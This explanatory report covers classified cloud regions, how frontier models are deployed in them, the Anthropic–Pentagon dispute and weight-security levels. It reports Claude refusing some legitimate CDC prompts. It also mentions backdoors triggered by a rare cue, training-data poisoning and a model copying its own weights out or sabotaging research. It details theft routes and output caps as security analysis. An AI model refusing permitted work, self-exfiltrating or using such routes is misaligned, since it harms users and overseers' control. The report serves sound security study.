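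The board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft published a probable cause of the intrusion in September 2023. It admitted to the board in November that this account was inaccurate, but did not correct it until the following March.

The identity system was the layer that failed. A classified region is better protected against this attack, because the air gap would stop an outsider from using a forged credential and a separate identity system should not accept a key from the commercial side. But Microsoft's consumer key was not supposed to open government mailboxes either. Only software enforced that boundary, and it contained a mistake. Classified regions also rely on software to separate one agency's work from another's.

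The board also noted that Microsoft had disclosed a separate intrusion in January 2024, in which another state's hackers reached some of the company's source code and internal systems. This may matter more for classified clouds than the stolen emails do, because someone with a copy of the code can take their time looking for flaws, which may also be present in the classified version. The board did not report that the hackers had altered any code.

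The Trump administration has since disbanded the board, which had been able to question a cloud company at length and publish what it learned.

### People who were already inside

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who administered computer systems, copied large numbers of secret files in Hawaii and gave them to journalists in 2013. Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared secret documents in an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. Both had Top Secret clearances and were allowed to use networks with no internet connection, so neither had to break in. Snowden carried files out on portable storage, and Teixeira typed out or photographed documents.

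The Snowden and Teixeira leaks were both failures of vetting and staff monitoring. Snowden's theft came before Amazon's classified cloud opened, and Teixeira's leak has no publicly known connection to a region run by a cloud company. Such a region would not necessarily have stopped either man, because it is supposed to give files to people with valid accounts.

Better records of who opens what can help only if somebody acts on them. The Air Force later found that some of Teixeira's supervisors knew he had been looking at intelligence he did not need, but they failed to report everything they knew.

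Every cloud region depends on system administrators, the job Snowden held. After his leak, the NSA introduced measures such as requiring two people for certain operations on raw data. In late 2015 Congress ordered an audit to find out whether the agency's limits on administrator accounts were working, and emptywheel questioned why it had taken two and a half years to start. MeriTalk reported that in 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general was still urging the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to do more to stop trusted users from copying, altering or destroying classified data.

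The public knows about Snowden and Teixeira because both shared their documents with other people. An administrator who passed files to a foreign intelligence service would want to keep it secret, so the known cases probably understate the problem.

### What the separation costs in money and time

Cloud companies do not appear to publish prices for their classified regions, so outsiders cannot calculate how much more an hour of computing costs there than in a commercial region. It almost certainly costs more, because the company has to pay for guarded buildings and cleared staff, and cleared engineers are scarce. Pentagon officials once raised the idea of Microsoft hiring US citizens to maintain its unclassified government cloud. Crowley told ProPublica that this was a nonstarter for the company because the extra labor costs would have made moving to the cloud too expensive for the government.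 He was defending a choice he had helped to make, but a Top Secret region does need US citizens to maintain it.

A classified region also loses some of the savings from sharing servers. Commercial clouds are cheap partly because their many customers need servers at different times. A region for intelligence agencies has far fewer customers, and many of them may need extra servers on the same day if there is a war or a terrorist attack. Either the company keeps spare servers for such days and charges for them, or some agencies have to wait.

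Agencies may still save money compared with running their own data centers. Edwards said in 2017 that the cloud had helped the CIA avoid the cost of maintaining decades-old systems, but Defense One did not report a figure. A company that already uses commercial clouds would have no old systems to retire, so it would pay the extra cost without those savings.

The classified clouds did not at first match the public clouds they copied. In June 2015, about ten months after Amazon's classified cloud opened, an engineer at the defense contractor Raytheon described problems with auto-scaling and expected fixes within six months, according to Fortune. IBM's weak description of the same feature had badly damaged its bid. Later suppliers also opened their Top Secret regions with only some of their services. Neither the CIA nor the suppliers seem to have published how often the suppliers meet the CIA's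 three-month target for adding new services.

New data centers take much longer to deliver than new services. The NSA's system went live in 2024, more than three years after AWS started construction, though Microsoft's protest may account for some of that time.

Outside software can also be slow to arrive. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer and other records, announced in December 2024 that its product was accredited and running in AWS's Top Secret region, years after it had approached AWS. Fear said at the same event that getting new technology into the NSA's air-gapped systems had traditionally been hard, and that he hoped the cloud would make it easier.

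The classified cloud has clearly made it faster for agencies to get and test software that is already on it. By 2017 the agencies had a classified version of Amazon's software marketplace, with more than 100 applications and 70 more on the way. Edwards said that the CIA could download an application in minutes, try it on its own data, and delete it if it was no good, whereas buying and testing one used to take months or years.

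## How do frontier AI models run inside classified clouds today?

Frontier developers train their models outside the classified regions and send in finished copies. Cloud companies such as AWS and Microsoft run the copies there with no connection back to the developer, so cleared staff can ask Claude or GPT Top Secret questions without anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI seeing them. The isolation also means that the developer gives up nearly all control over the copies.

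### Claude's way into the Top Secret cloud

On January 13, 2025, AWS opened Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, in its Top Secret cloud. A customer's software sends Bedrock a question and gets back an answer, and AWS maintains the machines. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the service opened with the upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Amazon model that turns text into lists of numbers so that software can search documents by meaning.

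Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its ordinary customers and released the upgraded version on October 22, 2024. AWS needed only a copy of the finished weights and the software to run them. The companies do not appear to have described how the copy got into the air-gapped region, but anything entering such a region has to come by controlled transfer. Anthropic does not publish the model's size, but 400 billion weights at two bytes each, for example, would take up 800 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

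Inspecting a model's files is harder. A security officer can scan an ordinary program for known viruses and a programmer can read its source code, but nobody can work out what a model will do by reading the billions of numbers it contains. A checksum shows that the file arrived unaltered, but somebody has to run the model to learn how it behaves.

The best public account of that testing comes from a lawsuit over the Pentagon's use of Claude. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), outside cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. Testers give the model prompts that resemble real work, then compare its answers with baseline results and with what people would say. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests, though it responds to feedback. The intelligence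 agencies may use a different procedure for their own systems.

These tests should catch a model that is bad at the work, but they are less likely to catch one that somebody has trained to misbehave on a rare cue, such as the name of a particular ship, because the testers would have to use that cue by chance.

The government also has to accredit the service that runs the model. AWS said Bedrock had "authority to operate", the usual term for this accreditation, in the Top Secret cloud. This approval doesn't mean the official who gave it vouched for Claude's answers.

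AWS suggested that analysts use Claude to draft intelligence reports, write code and search classified databases. For searches, software finds the relevant documents and adds them to the question, so the model can use them without retraining. AWS's own tools for this and for building agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, were not ready when the service opened.

The agencies were using AI in both Secret and Top Secret clouds by June 2025. At an Amazon event that month, Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, called a new chatbot and other AI tools in those clouds "a gamechanger", Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* reported.

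### How far behind the commercial versions are

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the Top Secret cloud 83 days after its commercial release, just inside the three-month target for new services that the CIA gave suppliers in 2019. Bedrock itself took much longer to get there. AWS had been selling it to commercial customers since September 2023.

| Model | Classified cloud | Commercial release | Arrival | Delay |
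|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Microsoft, Top Secret | March 2023 | May 2024 | About 14 months |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft, Top Secret | May 13, 2024 | January 16, 2025 | 248 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | AWS, Top Secret | October 22, 2024 | January 13, 2025 | 83 days |
| Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 | AWS, Secret-East | September 29, 2025 | November 22, 2025 | 54 days |
| GPT-5.2 | Microsoft, Secret and Top Secret | December 11, 2025 | January 15, 2026 | 35 days |

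The figure for Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, a version for national security customers, is approximate because it uses the release date of the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) announced the model and Bedrock together in the Secret region, which Bedrock reached ten months after the Top Secret region.

Accreditation caused much of the early delay at Microsoft. Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025) reports that the company had GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud in May 2024. But Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft service that supplies OpenAI's models, was not approved under ICD 503 until January 2025, according to Microsoft (2025). DefenseScoop reported that agencies could then use the newer GPT-4o for Top Secret work.

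Once officials have approved the service, the company can add a new model without starting again, which probably explains most of the improvement since. Customers also pushed for speed, and Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) credits their requests with bringing the release forward.

The agencies do not always have the latest model, even when models reach them after only a short delay. GPT-5.2 seems to be the newest model that AWS or Microsoft has announced for a Top Secret region, and by December 2026 it was almost a year old. Both companies have brought newer models to their unclassified government clouds. AWS made Claude Fable 5.1 available in GovCloud on September 1 (AWS, 2026), and Microsoft added three versions of GPT-5.6 to its equivalent cloud eight days later, according to its *Advancing trusted AI innovation with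 Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026).

Suppliers may not announce everything they install. The court order in the Pentagon lawsuit mentions news reports from around April 2026 that the NSA had begun deploying Mythos, a more recent Anthropic model, but gives no details of where it ran. The public record is therefore more reliable evidence of how quickly a model can get into a classified region than of which models are there now.

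### Who controls the copy

An analyst who uses Claude through Bedrock never receives the model's weights, which stay on AWS's machines. AWS does not appear to have published which of its staff can open the weight files. Some administrators presumably can, because the weights have to be readable in memory while the model runs. These administrators have security clearances, but Anthropic still has to trust AWS and the government to guard a copy of its most valuable property in buildings that most of Anthropic's staff cannot enter.

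Better hardware could reduce the number of people the developer has to trust. In March 2026 Microsoft made "confidential" virtual machines available at every classification level, partly to reduce the risk from insiders, according to Microsoft's *Azure Government*. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so someone who controls the server cannot simply read it. But most of a frontier model's computation runs on separate AI chips, which need similar protection to fully prevent an administrator from reading the data.

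Google offers its Gemini models on its own air-gapped cloud, so it does not have to trust a competitor with the model weights. But if the cloud is in a customer's own data center, Google has to trust the customer, who controls the building where the weights are stored.

Model developers cannot see the questions that users ask in a classified cloud. AWS said that Bedrock does not retain customers' queries, use them to improve the models or share them with the companies that made the models. The district court found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov, Anthropic's family of models for national security customers, comes with a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. On its commercial service, by contrast, Anthropic can detect activity it considers harmful as it happens, and can sometimes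 stop it.

Anthropic also cannot change a model once it is in place. The weights stay fixed, so the model does not learn from use or drift over time. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a replacement outside the classified cloud, which then goes through testing and approval like the original. The agencies can be sure that they are using the model they tested, but if Anthropic finds a serious fault, they have to agree to take a new one.

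Anthropic said in its *Brief of Petitioner*, filed with a federal appeals court in Washington in April 2026, that it had "no back door or remote kill switch" for models inside the government's secure systems. AWS could presumably shut down a model that it runs, and an agency can stop using one whenever it likes.

The Pentagon was less sure that Anthropic's influence ended at delivery. Emil Michael, who negotiated with the company for the Pentagon, submitted a list of ways Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery, and referred to Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that its engineers can reach a deployed model only with the Pentagon's permission and under its supervision.

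### Rules that the developer cannot check

To keep customers within its rules on its commercial service, Anthropic trains Claude to behave in certain ways, monitors use for signs of harm, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. In a classified region, the training still works because its effects are in the model's weights, but the monitoring can no longer stop anyone. According to the district court, the policy for military work was a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

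If an agency broke the policy, Anthropic would probably find out only if somebody told it, and much of the evidence would be classified. The Pentagon cited one occasion when Anthropic questioned how the military was using Claude. An Anthropic executive had brought up a military operation in conversation with a Pentagon software supplier. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

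Anthropic and the Pentagon nevertheless fell out over the policy in early 2026. The policy allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

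A contract rule that nobody could enforce still constrains a customer that intends to follow it, so Anthropic and the Pentagon had reason to fight over one. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. A commander who followed that rule might lose valuable time, even though Claude would have answered without the call. Anthropic denied that it wanted any veto over operations and offered to say so in the contract.

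The Pentagon also argued, in a memorandum by Michael, that Claude was a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or back doors, and that Anthropic might disable it or alter its behavior during a war. Anthropic replied that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept quiet. It also proposed narrower remedies, such as keeping Claude out of the systems where the two prohibited uses might arise.

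Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims and found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it. By then the government had backed away from its claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

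On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It took seriously the risk that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court does not appear to have answered yet, so one designation still stands. It is not publicly clear how much the agencies still use Claude in classified regions.

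The majority's worry makes sense even if Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, because a developer decides how cautious a model is during training and the customer has to accept the result. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said of Claude at the May hearing, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work."

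This had already happened on a small scale in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously. A model that refuses prompts because of its training will also refuse them inside an air gap, where a fix would take longer to arrive. Anthropic trains its Claude Gov models differently partly because ordinary versions may refuse to handle classified material.

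Training is therefore the only one of Anthropic's methods that would still restrain a user in a classified region, and it is imprecise. A model receives only the text of a request and any attached documents, which is usually not enough to determine whether a list of phone records belongs to foreign suspects under a court order or to Americans who shouldn't be under surveillance. If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse every such request, Claude would also block legitimate intelligence work, and the government's testers would probably notice and reject the model.

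The agencies have better tools for enforcing rules because they know who is using a model and why. Bedrock in the Top Secret cloud includes Guardrails, which lets a customer filter a model's inputs and outputs. An agency could use it to enforce a developer's policy, but the agency would choose the settings. Anthropic would have to take the agency's word that the filters were on, or persuade the government to let a cleared outsider check.

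### Training still happens outside

AWS and Microsoft have announced copies of finished models for their classified regions. The original weights stay with the developer on the commercial side, along with its training data, research code and unfinished models. The air gap protects the agencies' questions and one copy of each model, but not the original weights.

Classified clouds already have some of the software and hardware needed to train AI models. In January 2025, Microsoft got approval for its Top Secret cloud to offer services including Azure Machine Learning, which customers use to build and train their own models. That December, the company announced that it had added Nvidia H200 chips, which can both train and run large models, to its Secret and Top Secret clouds.

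An agency could use this equipment for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on the agency's own data. The new weights might reveal some of that data to anyone who questioned the model skillfully, so the agency would have to treat them as classified. The developer therefore probably could not take them out of the classified cloud and sell them.

Training a frontier model from scratch is a much larger job. An agency may have tried it secretly, but the AWS and Microsoft announcements describe supplying models that someone else has already trained.

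CoreWeave and Leidos want to go further by including training in their July 2026 plan to run CoreWeave's AI cloud in SCIF-accredited data centers. According to *Leidos, CoreWeave Team Up on Secure AI for National Security* (Edwards, 2026), the companies will offer the military and intelligence agencies classified services for training, evaluating, fine-tuning, running and monitoring models, using the same technology as CoreWeave's commercial cloud.

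Besides helping with accreditation, Leidos will prepare the agencies' data and adapt the system to their work. AWS and Microsoft spent years building their own cleared operations, while CoreWeave is in effect using an established contractor's. Constantin sees security clearance, more than a chip shortage, as the main constraint on the plan, and notes that CoreWeave also wants to rely less on a few very large commercial customers.

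The plan is the closest of these projects to what a frontier developer would need, because CoreWeave already rents chips to the biggest AI labs. But its intended customers are government agencies, so any model trained there would probably be for the government's own use. "Model training" could also mean an agency teaching a small model to recognize aircraft in satellite images, which takes a few chips, whereas training a successor to GPT-5.2 would take tens of thousands.

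## Would this kind of separation keep a foreign state from stealing model weights?

Probably not, if the developer also sells the model. A classified region could protect the copy inside it very well, but a thief needs only one copy, and frontier developers keep most of theirs on the commercial side. People who cite the cloud contracts as a precedent rarely spell out their argument, but it would have to go roughly like this:

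1. Classified regions withstand the most capable state attackers.
2. The measures that make this possible would also work for model weights.
3. A developer can keep every valuable copy of its weights behind those measures.
4. Therefore, a foreign state could not steal the weights.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. Each is open to some doubt, but the premise that every copy of the weights can stay inside is by far the most doubtful.

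### The five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for this kind of protection. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier developers, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skills, and described the level of protection a developer would need against each. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

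| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
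| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 matters most here. According to RAND, the leading state hackers can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, while even the most capable states give top priority to only a handful. A developer at SL4 might stop nearly every foreign intelligence service that tried to steal its weights, but still lose them to one that had made the theft a national priority.

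Even SL5 does not guarantee protection against a foreign state. RAND defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations", and concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. It expected that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, has since proposed a national effort to reach that level.

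In the SL5 Standard, dated March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues try to turn the top level into detailed requirements. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse the result. This first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specially designed chips. The aim is to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding they need it.

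### Do classified regions stop the best attackers?

Nobody outside government can say, because the agencies publish no tests of these regions and a successful spy would not reveal the theft. The agencies' wider record is not reassuring, since RAND lists several of them among organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

Two of those breaches involved hacking tools, which are probably the closest thing the agencies have to model weights because a thief can run them, whereas a stolen report covers one subject and goes out of date. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing material from a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools, and a court later convicted a former CIA programmer of leaking it. Stolen NSA tools also became public around that time, and the WannaCry attack used one of them to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Neither theft is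 publicly known to have involved a region run by a cloud company, but both agencies had air gaps, guarded buildings and cleared staff.

The SL5 benchmark also suggests that classified-grade protection isn't enough by itself. RAND requires protection equivalent to the rules for Top Secret and SCIF-only intelligence as one item on a long list that also includes eight independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail, and a search for software flaws nobody else has found.

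The experts interviewed for the study disagreed widely about what would stop a top state attacker. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to the most capable states. Given this disagreement, it is reasonable to conclude that stealing weights from a classified region is much harder than stealing them from an ordinary data center, though nobody can say with confidence how much harder.

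### Would the same measures protect weights?

Most of them would. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full standard on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department standard that the AWS Secret region already meets. The table compares their draft with a classified region. The final C2E terms are not public, so the classified column is based on the CIA's 2020 draft requirements and supplier announcements. "Unclear" means real regions may have the same control or a stricter one.

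| Control | Classified region | SL5 draft | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | No internet; links to government networks and approved customers | No outside connections; links only the developer's own secure sites | Match, with fewer organizations connected under SL5 |
| Long-distance links | Encrypted | Two encryption devices in a row, from different makers | Unclear whether regions also use two; government can use stronger devices |
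| Buildings | SCIF code; government accredits | Parts of the SCIF code; the company certifies itself | Similar construction, weaker check |
| Stray signals | Shielding under the SCIF code | Shielded rooms, plus shielded racks for the weights | SL5 adds racks; unclear whether regions use them |
| Inner enclave | Software separates the agencies' work | A separate air-gapped network for weights, with a hardware cap on outgoing data | SL5 adds the enclave; unclear whether regions have one for AI models |
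| Staff | Government clearances; joint monitoring with the CIA | Private vetting; two people present in secure areas; two approvals for critical operations on weights | Government vetting is stronger; unclear whether regions have the same two-person rules |
| Supply chain | Supplier checks down to third-level subcontractors; government can order replacements | Deeper supplier checks, physical inspection, security features built into AI chips | SL5 adds chip features; government has more power over suppliers |
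| Incoming data | Inspection at the boundary | Inspection, plus screening for data meant to corrupt a model | SL5 adds screening, but no reliable method exists |

The biggest addition is the inner enclave, where every job that needs direct access to the weights happens, including training, answering questions, and studying how the model works. Staff must test and digitally sign all code before it enters, and nobody inside can try out new commands at a keyboard. Researchers do their experimental programming elsewhere on the air-gapped network, where they cannot access the weights. Each enclave must fit in one building. Enclaves cannot connect to one another directly, so staff must carry large transfers between them on encrypted drives.

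The cap on outgoing data works because weights are very large. For SL4, RAND suggests limiting the total data leaving the protected area over all network connections to about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. If the model takes up 800 gigabytes, that is 40 gigabytes a year, and a thief who used the entire allowance would need 20 years. The thief could shorten this to five years by compressing the model to 200 gigabytes, storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, as engineers often do despite some loss of quality, but by then the model would be badly out of date.

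A cap on outgoing data would protect model weights better than it would protect intelligence. It would hardly help the CIA, because a message of a few hundred bytes can contain an informant's name.

Thiergart and colleagues warn, though, that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the results researchers need to take out, and they have not yet set a figure. At SL5, RAND also limits the total data leaving an isolated network to 50 gigabytes a month by any route, including disks and paper. The compressed model in this example could get out within that limit in four months, so its safety would depend on the several people who must approve each release. Some of the experts considered such caps extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

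The draft is weaker than a real classified region where a company has to do what the government would normally do. A company can ask an employee to complete a form modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire, but it can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. It normally cannot buy the NSA's best encryption devices or use the government's trusted chip suppliers unless it works for the government. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a company's certification of its own building gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The US government could fill these gaps by vetting staff, inspecting buildings and sharing equipment.

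The classified precedent offers no solution to some problems specific to AI. Developers have to bring in enormous amounts of outside data for training, and an attacker can plant material in it to make the model misbehave later. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker. They also count the model as a possible insider, because a capable enough model might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out. Many of the defenses against spies would help with this too, but they leave measures designed specifically for it to a later draft.

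The second premise holds up fairly well. RAND doubted that standard cloud services could provide even the isolated storage that SL4 calls for, but thought a more specialized service might. A classified region is one such service. The measures would make weights much harder to steal from any site that adopted them.

### A thief needs only one copy

Intelligence analysts write Top Secret reports on Top Secret networks, and the reports normally stay there. Nobody has a legitimate reason to keep a copy on an ordinary office server, so the agency loses little by forbidding it. An AI developer, by contrast, creates model weights in commercial data centers, sells access to them from there, and later sends a copy into the classified region.

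RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect its weights: training, research on the trained model, the company's own use of the model, the service it offers the public, and installations that another organization runs independently. The copies of Claude and GPT in classified regions are closest to the last. Even if AWS and Microsoft guard those copies perfectly, a spy can still try to steal the weights from the other four settings.

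Some copies of the weights are easy to overlook. During a long training run, engineers regularly save the unfinished weights so that they can resume after a failure. A researcher may make a temporary copy for an experiment and forget to delete it. RAND treats stealing such extra copies as a separate method of attack and gives examples from other fields. Thieves stole a laptop holding a Veterans Affairs employee's copies of records on 17.5 million veterans and service members. Uber lost user data from backups that it guarded less carefully than the main database.

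Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of keeping a copy outside the classified site. Suppose a foreign state has a 5 percent chance each year of stealing a model from a commercial site and a 0.5 percent chance of stealing it from a classified one. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both thefts that year is 0.95 × 0.995, or about 94.5 percent.

| Where the copies are | Chance of theft in a year |
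|---|---|
| Commercial site only | 5% |
| Both sites | About 5.5% |
| Classified site only | 0.5% |

Adding the well-protected copy slightly increases the risk, because it gives the thief another place to try. Making the classified site impossible to breach would lower the total risk only from 5.5 to 5 percent. The developer has to remove the commercial copy to get it down to 0.5 percent.

The two risks are probably not independent, because the sites share software and suppliers, and one flaw might expose both. This hardly changes the result, since the combined risk must lie between 5 and 5.5 percent however the two are related. The number of commercial sites could matter much more. With ten of them, each with an independent 5 percent risk, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 40 percent. The total would be lower for real sites run by the same company, because they have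 many weaknesses in common.

A developer that follows either of the main SL5 documents must still decide what to do with the copies of its weights that serve paying customers. RAND would keep weights on an isolated network "except for production use", and calls for more research on how to serve customers at SL5. The network that Thiergart and colleagues describe supports training, research and a company's internal use of its models, but the public cannot reach any part of it.

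The third premise is therefore false for any model that a developer sells in the usual way. It could become true if the developer stopped selling the model, or found a way to sell it from inside the boundary, which would limit its training and sales.

### What partial protection would still be worth

The strict version of the argument fails, but a developer might still have good reason to put some of its models behind a classified-style boundary. The sum above assumes that the same model exists both inside and outside the boundary. If a company sells one model and uses a more powerful one only for its own research, it could keep every copy of the research model inside. The risk to that model would then be 0.5 percent, even if a thief stole the commercial one.

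Thiergart and colleagues mainly have this case in mind. If they are right about how valuable such internal models will become, the models most worth stealing may also be the ones developers least need to put on commercial servers.

A developer could also protect a model for a limited time before releasing it. If it kept every copy inside for the first six months and then added a commercial copy, the chance of theft over the first year would be about 3 percent under the same invented risks, compared with 5 percent for a model kept at the commercial site throughout. A theft in the second half of the year would probably also do less damage, because competitors would have had time to catch up.

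To get the full benefit, the developer would have to train the model inside the separated facility too. If it trained the model at a commercial site and then moved it, a spy could have taken a nearly finished version before the move. The developer would also have to find and delete every saved copy left behind.

Better security short of SL5 is also worth having. Most state operations are not top priorities, and measures that defeat the routine ones would force a foreign government to use its best people and tools on the few targets it wanted most. Those tools include secret software flaws, which others may discover and fix once a spy uses them, so a government has some reason to hold them back.

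Still, the boundary would protect only what is kept inside it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) examines the research knowledge used to build a model. Developers can keep weights in a few places, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. A foreign state with enough chips might use it to train a similar model without the original weights. According to the study, leaks of this knowledge are harder to prevent than theft of weights, though not impossible, and it sets out a parallel five-level scale for protecting the knowledge.

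### Could hardware protect the copies outside?

If a developer cannot remove its commercial copies, it could try to make them useless to a thief. Encrypted storage is not enough, because the weights have to be readable while the model runs. Confidential computing, the approach behind Microsoft's "confidential" virtual machines, closes much of this gap by confining the decrypted weights to a protected part of a chip. In outline, it would work like this:

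1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the commercial data center.
2. The chip produces a signed report, based on a secret key built into it at the factory, which identifies the chip and the software it is running.
3. The developer's system checks the report and releases the decryption key only if both are approved.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected area, answers the customer's question, and lets out only the answer.

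An administrator who copied the files would get encrypted data without the key. In the invented example, if this protection cut the risk at the commercial site from 5 percent to 1 percent, the combined risk would fall from about 5.5 percent to 1.5 percent. Better hardware at the commercial site would therefore help far more than any improvement to the classified site.

The experts in the 2024 study strongly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, though RAND did not yet consider it ready for production. Two years later it is closer, and Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it into commercial use. The experts they consulted ranked it fourth among all AI security priorities.

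This kind of separation is not yet strong enough for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection for the AI chip's memory still depends partly on the server's ordinary processor, and that chip makers do not promise their chips will withstand physical attacks. A state that could get an agent into the data center with the right equipment might still steal the weights. An intruder might also combine several approved operations, each harmless on its own, in a way that leaks the weights. Fixing such problems takes years because the chip maker has to design the security features before manufacturing begins.

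Gekker and colleagues also describe a more ambitious device, a secure weight module, which experts ranked eighth. Banks and internet security companies already keep their most sensitive encryption keys in sealed devices that can use the keys without releasing them. A secure weight module would do the same for an entire AI model. It would have no operating system for an intruder to take over and would accept only the few instructions needed to run the model. Its circuits would have no path for the weights to leave the device, and it could erase secrets if someone tried to open it.

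A working module is probably several years away. The companies best placed to make it resistant to tampering by states estimate that this part alone would take 18 months to four years. The module would also have to run large models without slowing them much, and Gekker and colleagues suggest a target of less than 10 percent slowdown. Some of them disclose business interests, mostly in testing and monitoring rather than hardware.

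The basic module would only run finished models. It would not protect the weights during training, so a developer would still need another way to secure its training sites.

Even a perfect module would have to let answers out, so it could not by itself prevent distillation. Researchers have shown over decades how a sealed device can use an encryption key without revealing it, but no comparable body of work exists for AI models. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving customers less detailed output, adding small random changes, and looking for suspicious patterns of questions, but they consider the problem unsolved for many uses of AI.

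## Could an AI developer train behind such a boundary and still sell its models?

A developer could probably train a frontier model behind such a boundary if it had a large enough site and researchers willing to work without the internet. Selling the model from there is harder. A connection fast enough to serve a popular chatbot would also let a thief send out the weights in minutes, so the developer would have to accept far fewer customers or keep another copy of the model outside the boundary.

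### How much computing there is

C2S allowed the agencies to order up to $600 million of services. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. The sums aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a limit on what the agencies could buy and the second is the most Amazon plans to spend. But AWS clearly expects government AI to be a much larger business than the CIA's original cloud.

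The investment should add nearly 1.3 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity, measured by the electricity it can draw, across AWS's Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. For comparison, San Diego uses about 0.8 GW on average. GovCloud is not classified, and Amazon has not said how much of the new capacity will go to the classified regions or whether the 1.3 GW includes power for cooling.

AWS planned to break ground in 2026. On June 30, Dave Levy of AWS still described 1.3 GW as "the goal", according to Washington Technology. AWS does not appear to have announced since then that any of that capacity is running.

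Commercial sites of about that size already exist. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images and permits, counts 99 of them with a combined 15.7 GW for computing alone. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) also lists planned sizes and notes that about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

| Site or plan | Power | Status in late 2026 |
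|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | Running |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | Running; 1,925 MW planned for 2028 |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | Running |
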